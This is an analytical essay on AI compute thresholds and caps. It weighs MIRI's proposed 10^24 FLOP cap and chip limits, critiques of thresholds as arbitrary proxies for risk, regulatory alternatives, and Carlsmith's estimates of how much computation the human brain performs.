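MIRI says its goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. MIRI doesn't think anyone can locate the point where AI becomes dangerous, so it can't set the cap a little below that point. Companies forecast the performance of large models from small ones, using scaling laws that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text. But it's hard to tell from an error rate alone whether a model can, for example, carry out AI research. Forecasters can relate compute to benchmark scores instead, but they must then show that the benchmark resembles real work, which is notoriously difficult. Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving fast.

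MIRI describes its figures as gambles. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute using the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. The agreement would leave runs below 10²² FLOP unsupervised, on the bet that nobody can do it with a hundredth as much compute, even with some illegal research. For runs between these limits, inspectors would check that developers use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement needs this list because it also bans research into better training methods, which would otherwise let developers train increasingly capable models with the same compute.

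The abilities of existing models are another reason for caution. When MIRI explained its figures, AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI did not regard the models of the time as dangerous in the sense that matters for the agreement, but it worried that they might need to improve only a little to become so. Automated research was a particular worry, because inspectors would struggle to enforce a research ban if many people had AI that could do the research.

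MIRI compares this position to driving through fog towards a cliff. A driver who knows the cliff is there but has almost no idea how far away it is should slam on the brakes. On this view, not knowing where the danger begins is a reason to stop early, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue.

The comparison to a car approaching a cliff gives a good reason to limit training compute but doesn't help much with choosing the limit, since it would support 10²³ or 10²⁵ just as well as 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues also count between 50 and 100 models already above 10²⁴ by mid-2025, none of which caused a catastrophe. The best reply is that better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so an amount that was safe in 2025 may not be safe later. Scher and colleagues accept that they use the performance of existing models to judge which amounts of compute appear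 safe. The evidence for a low cap is therefore much the same as the evidence for a threshold near the frontier, with a large safety margin added. MIRI hasn't estimated the probability that the danger point lies below 10²⁴, so we can't use that probability to measure how cautious the margin is.

Part of the margin allows for delay, since MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP when the cap begins would achieve what a run of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieved at the time of writing. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI describes as near the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap could permit new models about as good as those two. MIRI suspects that the compute needed is actually falling much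 faster than the estimate.

A higher cap would be easier to monitor, because inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴. MIRI gave this little weight. But it did set the lower threshold as high as 10²² FLOP to spare ordinary users and people doing computing unrelated to AI, and it thinks a hobbyist won't cross that threshold by accident. A run at the cap itself would cost around a million dollars.

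People with other aims might choose different caps. MIRI suggests that someone mainly worried about unemployment could want a cap so low that no new model surpasses the existing ones, since even small improvements might eliminate jobs. MIRI expects the unacceptable level to be somewhere above the existing frontier, but it recommends staying below the frontier because it doesn't know how far above.

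### The limit on unmonitored chips

A cap on total computation is hard to enforce if people can do the training out of sight. The MIRI agreement therefore requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check its use. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate how long such a cluster would take to reach the cap, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed:

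10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ s ≈ 730 days.

With 16-bit arithmetic it would take four years. MIRI thinks that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it, though MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small. On the same assumptions, the cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a developer has to seek approval.

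The limit on undeclared clusters does much less to protect the post-training rule. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so a small group could download a powerful free model and train it further than the agreement permits within three months. That much training is not negligible, but it is modest by commercial standards. If DeepSeek spent about a fifth of R1's compute on post-training, as Erben and colleagues report, it used roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the post-training limit.

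The opposite complaint is that 16 chips is far too low a limit. A cluster of that size would need about a thousand years to match Grok 4's training compute, even with 8-bit arithmetic, and Grok 4 didn't cause a catastrophe. A somewhat larger cluster would still need centuries to train a comparable model unless training methods improved a great deal. MIRI's caution makes sense only if such improvement could plausibly happen despite the research ban.

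### Whether any of the figures come from the brain

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is sixteen times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, and close to the top of a range that Aguirre quotes for the brain's capacity. The drafters may have started from an estimate of the brain's computation.

The annotations to Article V of a closely related treaty, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the same reasons for the 16-chip limit as the MIRI agreement. The limit is consistent with the training thresholds, training on so few chips probably poses little risk, and hardly any individuals own that many. Governments can easily find clusters of 100,000 chips, and probably those of 10,000, but may struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100, which is a reason not to set the limit lower. The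 drafters also expect to revise the figure, perhaps to eight chips. A footnote to the treaty's Article II describes 16 as twice the number that the book had called clearly safe. None of these reasons involves the brain, and neither MIRI's explanation of its training thresholds nor Miotti's treaty mentions it.

Aguirre comes closer. In his 2024 text he estimated the speed at which an AI system would keep pace with human thought, starting from leaked figures for GPT-4, which used 560 trillion FLOP for each token of text. He judged that about seven tokens a second would be enough:

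5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token × 7 tokens/s ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

He gave the result as about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and widened it to a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. In an example in the same text, he paired a training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP with a speed limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the top of that range. He presumably chose this limit to keep AI near human speed. In a footnote, he called it interesting that the range matches very rough estimates of the brain's computational capacity. He also noted that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s sustained for 30 years comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's training compute.

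Aguirre's proposal for compute caps does use a brain estimate, but he did not derive either cap from it. He calculated the speed from GPT-4 and then noticed that it agreed with the brain estimate. The match is loose, since he calls both figures rough and the range spans a factor of ten. Elsewhere he suggests that a tenfold increase in training compute could matter a lot, by analogy with bears and humans, whose neuron counts differ about tenfold.

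The 2025 speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is 10,000 times higher than the one in the earlier example, and much too high to have come from the brain estimates Aguirre mentioned. It was more likely influenced by OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Aguirre estimates that o3 spent 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in a set of visual puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. By that estimate, matching human speed would take about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This is the same as the 2025 limit, though he doesn't say he based the limit on it. If he did, a cap meant to hold AI to human speed rose 10,000-fold because developers had found a way to run their models that uses more computation, while estimates of the brain had not changed.

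### The benefits a cap would forgo

The main objection to a low cap is that it would outlaw training the kind of model that people already use every day, with large benefits and no catastrophe so far. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would forgo useful capabilities, hurt the industry and financial markets, and give up America's lead in AI. It would also restrict scientific research, which they say is normally a bad idea, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the alternative is worse, partly because whoever controlled a superintelligence might hold unprecedented power.

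Scher and colleagues would make the cap less disruptive mainly by exempting existing models. People could keep using any model created before the agreement, regardless of its training compute, and could adapt it with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. Data centres could stay in private hands and keep running these models under supervision. The technical body could also allow exceptions, including training above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Miotti's treaty has no exemption for existing models, and its ban on possession would be very hard to enforce today because developers have released many large models for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now prevent people from using those models.

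Scher and colleagues also cite arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The precedent shows that states can agree to cut back, but compute is a far less direct measure of danger than a warship's tonnage. The MIRI agreement also differs from the treaty in leaving the largest models in service.

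Aguirre argues that the world would lose surprisingly little, because many of the most useful systems are narrow and need far less compute. By his account, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is below even Miotti's threshold for regulation. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb's view that models at the level of GPT-4 could drive 20 or 30 years of extraordinary economic growth. But Aguirre was defending caps that would allow models of that size. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the general-purpose models he has in mind would be available only because of the exemption, and nobody could train a successor on the same scale to correct their faults.

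His other argument is about timing. If humanity waits, it can still build more powerful AI once that is safe, and almost everyone will enjoy the benefits, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent. He admits that slower medical progress would be a real loss. The loss grows with the length of the wait, and Scher and colleagues expect that it could be decades, during which many people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. Waiting is still the better choice if the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10 per cent. The case for it is much weaker for someone who puts the risk at a small fraction of that, or who doubts that a cap would reduce it.

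The exemption also makes the agreement less safe the longer governments take to adopt it. It covers every model that exists on the day the agreement takes effect, so any larger model trained before then would be permanently exempt, and a developer that expected a ban would have reason to finish its biggest run first. Users could make exempt models more capable without further training, for instance through better prompting, which the agreement does not restrict. Scher and colleagues recognise that their framework works only if it begins before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, governments would also need controls on inference.

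## The case that compute thresholds are arbitrary

Supporters of a filter or a cap have to pick a number, and critics often call it arbitrary. The word covers four complaints: nothing special happens at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP; legislators chose the number for political convenience; compute is a poor guide to risk wherever the line is drawn; and the rule burdens harmless large models while missing harmful small ones. These complaints need separate answers because a number with no special status can still pick out the right models, but even a carefully chosen number is useless if compute is the wrong thing to measure.

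Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes most of these complaints and concludes that thresholds in their current form would probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, she headed the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* summarizes her argument for policymakers.

### Whether the exact number means anything

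Hooker found that none of the policies she examined explained why the line was at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP rather than higher or lower. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, made a similar point about SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They knew of no finding in the machine-learning literature that models above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters didn't claim otherwise, but wanted a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. The European Commission has since given a similar reason for 10²⁵, and that reason supports a line near the largest models without favouring any exact figure.

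Some published thresholds were meant only as examples. In 2024 the company Gladstone AI produced a report for the US State Department that proposed licensing AI development, with different rules for different amounts of training compute. One commentator treated the numbers as the report's key proposal. Its authors replied that every threshold in it only illustrated how a regulator could calculate a consistent set, and that any concrete figure might be out of date very soon. The report had said so in several places. The commentator accepted the correction but thought that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and that authors should therefore only use examples they would be willing to see adopted.

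Defenders of thresholds reply that the law is full of numbers like this. A fixed age of majority spares courts from assessing every teenager's maturity, although nobody matures overnight at eighteen. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), discusses a similar example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

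That is a good answer to the complaint about the exact number, but it doesn't show that 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly the right threshold. Hooker accepts that speed limits and blood-alcohol limits work. She thinks fixed limits suit quantities that follow a stable, roughly bell-shaped distribution, whereas the compute used for AI models is heavily skewed and changes fast. The shape of the distribution matters less than she suggests, because a fixed limit can work for a skewed quantity if a given level always carries the same risk. The speed of change matters much more, because driving at 55 mph on a given road is about as dangerous as it was ten years ago, while 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a more capable model every year.

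Proposed compute caps also vary far more than proposed ages of majority. A country debating its age of majority might consider anything from 16 to 21, a factor of about 1.3, while proposed compute caps run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

### Whether politics chose the number

When MIRI published its reasons for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a reader commented that the existing legal thresholds reflected political feasibility and not safety analysis. A reply to the comment agreed. The evidence for their claim is mostly circumstantial. Hooker pointed out that no deployed model met President Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ when she wrote. A rule is easier to adopt if it burdens no one at first. But a regulator who cared only about unfamiliar models would also choose a threshold that no deployed model met, so Hooker's observation fits both explanations.

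There is better evidence that legislators borrowed from one another. Hooker cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thought the values in Biden's order had "huge signaling power", and she thinks they probably shaped the European debate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order as the reference point for most state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the order's, so the Europeans did not simply copy the figure.

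Bargaining also changed the conditions attached to the compute threshold. Critics of SB 1047 warned that falling prices would bring more developers above 10²⁶, so its sponsors added a minimum training cost of $100 million. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had the same minimum, plus a $5 million minimum for distilled models, probably because DeepSeek had just released a cheap, capable distilled model. New York later dropped the reference to distillation and adopted California's revenue test.

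A political origin is only a minor problem for a filter. A filter is used to decide which models a small staff should examine, so it is reasonable to consider the cost to companies and the regulator's capacity. These considerations are much less relevant to a cap, because what an industry will tolerate is not evidence of how much compute is dangerous. This objection mostly doesn't apply to MIRI's figure, since few people would choose 10²⁴ to please the industry. It might apply to a real treaty, because the United States and China would have to negotiate the number and could easily settle on one for reasons unrelated to safety.

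Enforcement is a better practical reason for moving a cap. Another of MIRI's readers thought someone might be able to build a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in little more than a day. The reader argued that no government could police computation on that scale, so a plan should not depend on policing it.

### Whether compute tracks risk

Hooker's evidence that size is a poor guide to ability comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranks freely available language models by their scores on standard tests. Over two years, the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent, and a growing number of larger models did worse than the best small ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Hooker's own lab, beat BLOOM,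 with 176 billion. She attributes these gains to cleaner data, better fine-tuning, and techniques that let a model reason longer or look things up when someone uses it. Most of these add little to training compute.

The comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because Hooker sorted the models by parameters and not by compute, which also depends on the amount of data. By the Commission's approximation, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

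6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A model with 180 billion parameters takes the same amount of compute to train if its developer uses about 670 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have taken as much compute to train, or more.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the relationship with compute directly. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted an equation of this form:

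ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + b × log C + release period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and the remainder is what is specific to each model. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, and it rose by 0.79 for every tenfold increase in compute. That multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so ten times the compute would raise an expected score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

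Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. The developer's identity explained about 14 per cent, and nearly half was specific to the individual model. Even within the same company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th percentile to do equally well. On this evidence, Hooker was right that compute is a poor guide to the ability of a typical model.

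The results were very different for the leading models. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their earliest period, and 88 per cent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their latest. These are only two models, and the data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. But the result suggests that compute identified the most capable models fairly well until then, which is what a filter near the frontier has to do.

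A FLOP count does not measure how dangerous a model is. As Hooker notes, two models trained with the same compute have the same FLOP count even if one has had thorough safety training and the other has had none. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Many scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have developed erratically. A threshold may therefore suit some risks better than others, which supports Hooker's request that governments specify the risks they have in mind.

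### Harmless models above the line and harmful ones below it

Schauer calls a rule overinclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose and underinclusive if it misses cases within it. Biden's separate, lower threshold for biological models seems to have been both. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, and Hooker saw no sign that the model was much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

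Small models can be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. When researchers had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

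General-purpose models raise the same problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They also ask why hundreds of small models working together should count as safer than one large model. Even combining models within one company can create risk, for example if a highly capable agent lacks knowledge of dangerous biology but can call on a weaker model that has it.

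In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined whether regulators could solve this by lowering the compute threshold. He used past cases to estimate the work involved in disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, then measured how much computation models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need to do it. Ten old Nvidia V100 chips would be enough for any of the campaigns and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. All the ordinary tasks he measured, such as transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, needed more computation than the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also block that legitimate work.

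Puri measured the computation needed to use models, not to train them, and assumed that models of this size were good enough for the job. His results are therefore a stronger argument against limits on hardware and inference than against training thresholds. Fraud and disinformation were also never the main targets of the American thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds written the month after Newsom's veto, concedes that they are badly suited to problems such as fake sexual images or racial bias. It argues that they are useful for catching abilities that no model has yet, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, because these will probably appear first in the largest models. This is a reasonable argument for thresholds near the frontier, but it covers only the first appearance of a dangerous ability, and the article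 deliberately leaves aside what to do when smaller models acquire it.

Thresholds may also encourage developers to get more out of less compute. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that they add to an incentive every company already has. If the threshold is a filter, the extra incentive is probably small, because developers care more about saving money on chips than about avoiding some reports. Under a cap, better methods would be the only legal way to train a more capable model, so unless there were also a research ban like MIRI's, the incentive would be very strong.

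### Rules that outlast their proxies

LawAI uses the term "misspecification" for a rule whose proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. Sometimes the drafting is careless. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. In other cases the technology changes. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording equipment because Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, but its definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. MP3 players made the law obsolete within six years, and a court ruled that it did not apply to a player that copied its music from a computer.

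The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the American control on supercomputer exports, which was meant to keep the machines out of foreign weapons programmes. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the 1991 limit.

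Raising the threshold kept ordinary computers out of the rule for a while. But by the late 1990s, people could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine no longer indicated how much computing power a buyer could assemble. The government still kept the measure until 2006. A regulator can correct a badly placed threshold by moving it, but that doesn't help when the measure no longer tracks the capability being regulated.

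LawAI expects compute thresholds to become both too broad and too narrow, because cheaper chips will bring more models above the line and better methods will make those below it more capable. It recommends that lawmakers write the purpose of a threshold into the law, review it often and let an agency change it quickly. Agencies can sometimes act quickly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department issued a rule against chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits on exports to China, and the rule took effect in less than a week. But it came a year after those limits, and Nvidia had been selling the chips in the meantime.

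### What regulators could use instead

An alternative is to test what a model can do. Companies mostly take this approach in their own safety policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum, an industry body, considers compute useful at best as an initial filter. In principle, a regulator could go further and limit the estimated risk itself, as aviation authorities do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But AI regulators lack the long records of failures that aviation authorities work from.

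If capability tests decided whether a law applies at all, a developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring the developer under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Transformer's article argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would cost enough to ruin many start-ups and would waste thousands of evaluations on obviously harmless models. Heim and Koessler regard the choice between compute and tests as a false one, and their two-stage scheme uses both.

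Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The United States already regulates banks and insurers similarly, because their products change too fast to regulate one by one. The duties would extend to problems that no model-based rule covers, such as poor protection of secret training methods or failure to notice a saboteur on the staff. Regulators would also no longer have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, or how to count the training compute of a model that keeps learning while people use it.

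Like the figures in the Gladstone report, the $1 billion is only an illustration, and nothing special happens at that level of spending either. The proposal's advantage is that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Its main gap is that it would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such models spread widely. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient and worry that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

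The number of users is worse for catching new dangers, because nobody knows it until after release and it is zero for a model that a company uses only internally. It does indicate how much damage would follow if a popular system failed or an attacker took control of it. That damage can be serious even if the model has no dangerous abilities of its own. The number of users could therefore supplement a compute threshold but not replace it.

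Hooker suggests that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models instead of using a fixed threshold. An index combining compute with other measures, such as tests for specific risks, would determine the ranking, and biological models could be ranked separately from general-purpose ones. The EU also uses a relative measure for the risk of poverty, which it defines as an income below 60 per cent of the median. Hooker's approach would give evaluators a steady supply of work, but it would select the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or many were dangerous. Critics could also call the choice of percentage and index weights arbitrary.

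American states have mostly combined compute thresholds with financial ones. New York's law and a Massachusetts bill both use California's test of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS calculates that this test would cover three models, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, because they were the only ones that Epoch AI's estimates placed above 10²⁶ in May 2026. The true number is probably higher, since developers seldom publish their compute. A Michigan bill uses spending instead of FLOP, covering developers that spent more than $5 million on a model's compute and more than $100 million on all their models in the past year. CSIS thinks the drafters wanted to catch cheap models like DeepSeek's R1, which came out of a much more expensive research programme.

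Every condition that a law joins with "and" removes some models from its scope, so these combinations spare harmless models and small firms but also miss more of the dangerous ones. Joining conditions with "or" has the opposite effect. The EU does this by letting the Commission designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. California considered a much weaker version, which would have let the attorney general report the danger from smaller developers to the legislature but not act on it without a new law. The final act left this out.

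Governments can also regulate AI without a published test. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. Officials who judge each case can consider everything a FLOP count leaves out. But developers can't predict these decisions or easily challenge them, which makes the decisions arbitrary in a more troubling sense than a round-number threshold.

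### Filters, caps and the cost of mistakes

A common defence of compute thresholds is that a threshold that only triggers evaluation doesn't have to be as accurate as one that bans training. This is true for harmless models above the threshold, because evaluators can clear them, whereas a ban would stop anyone from training them. But neither rule covers dangerous models below the threshold, so the defence fails for those.

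A regulator can lower the threshold to catch more of the dangerous models, but that means more models to test under a filter or more models forbidden under a cap. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A European filter would need enough staff to test them, while a cap at the same level would mean giving them up.

The objection that the exact number is arbitrary is also more serious for a cap than for a notification threshold. A developer slightly above the European threshold has to file a notification and can argue for an exemption. MIRI says it isn't tied to its figures, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would ban training another model on the scale of R1, which took four times that much compute, while a cap of 10²⁵ would allow it.

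Compute is also a worse proxy for ability at the level where MIRI would put the line. Mertens and colleagues found that it largely explained the performance of the leading models, while below the frontier the developer's methods mattered much more. They estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much from the same compute as others. Two models just under a cap of 10²⁴ could therefore differ enormously in ability. MIRI's plan to freeze training methods directly addresses this, since compute is a better guide when little else can change, but a low cap without a research ban would leave the problem in place. Even with the ban, specialised biological tools could be dangerous at far lower compute, and neither a cap at 10²⁴ nor a filter at 10²⁵ would stop someone from training them.

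## How much computation the human brain does

The brain can add to the evidence from existing AI models only if people can estimate its computation reasonably well. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the full report behind the summary that gave the bridge analogy. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He estimates how much computation would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. The computer has to match the brain's results, but it doesn't have to work like a brain or be conscious.

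Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists still know very little about how the brain processes information. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate as much as they liked. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information.

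### Counting the signals between neurons

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect, called the synapse's weight, differs between synapses.

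Carlsmith puts most trust in what he calls the mechanistic method, which means estimating the computation needed to model these signals well enough to reproduce the brain's abilities. Events inside a neuron matter to the rest of the brain only if they change the signals it sends, so the model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The core of the estimate is a multiplication:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse = FLOP/s

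Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The synapse count is based on an assumed 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Nobody has an exact count, because anatomists need an electron microscope to see synapses, which start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.

Many older calculations assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Some neurons can, but recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these recordings may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith bases his estimate of the average rate mainly on the energy that spikes use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer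 layer, have enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes a second, or 0.94 if every assumption understates the energy needed. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. If the true average were 10, the top of his range for the brain's computation would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The computation per spike is the most disputed of the three factors and accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in the range. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. But the effect of a real spike builds up and fades over milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model that.

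Synapses also change as a person learns, and Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Neuroscientists don't agree on how it works, though several of the rules they have proposed would take little computation. In the simplest, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, and each change takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train AI models, would roughly double the computation needed to run the network. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike is somewhat more than these possibilities require.

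The multiplication also assumes that a synapse costs nothing while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened there. With an update every millisecond and one FLOP per update, the total is

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 updates per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The choice between counting spikes and counting time steps can therefore matter more than any of the three factors. Carlsmith counts spikes because he regards skipping idle synapses as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle. AI chips have often failed to skip the equivalent operations, which are multiplications by zero. The chip company Cerebras estimated that these make up 50 to 98 per cent of the multiplications in ordinary AI hardware. The European Commission's formula for training compute counts them, so a brain estimate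 that leaves out idle synapses is not quite comparable to a legal threshold.

### How complicated a single neuron is

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. But a program may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, while the average synapse receives at most about one spike in that time. Carlsmith compares several models of a neuron, each multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons:

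| Model of one neuron | FLOP per update | Time between updates | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 2 × 10⁷ | 1 ms | about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a set of equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane. Izhikevich's model reproduces many of the same firing patterns with much less computation. Carlsmith thinks that 10¹¹ Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would be more than enough, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists would agree. That gives firing decisions the same range as synapses, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

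The last row of the table is the best evidence for a much higher figure. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) started with a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and trained an artificial neural network to predict its output from its input. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough. The seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, so a brain made of such neurons would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

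Carlsmith takes this result seriously but gives it limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were trying to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely, which the brain's performance may not depend on. A network that predicts a neuron also isn't necessarily equivalent to it, just as a hurricane can't do everything that the supercomputer needed to predict it can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, in which researchers would try to teach a living neuron a task that the network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a great deal.

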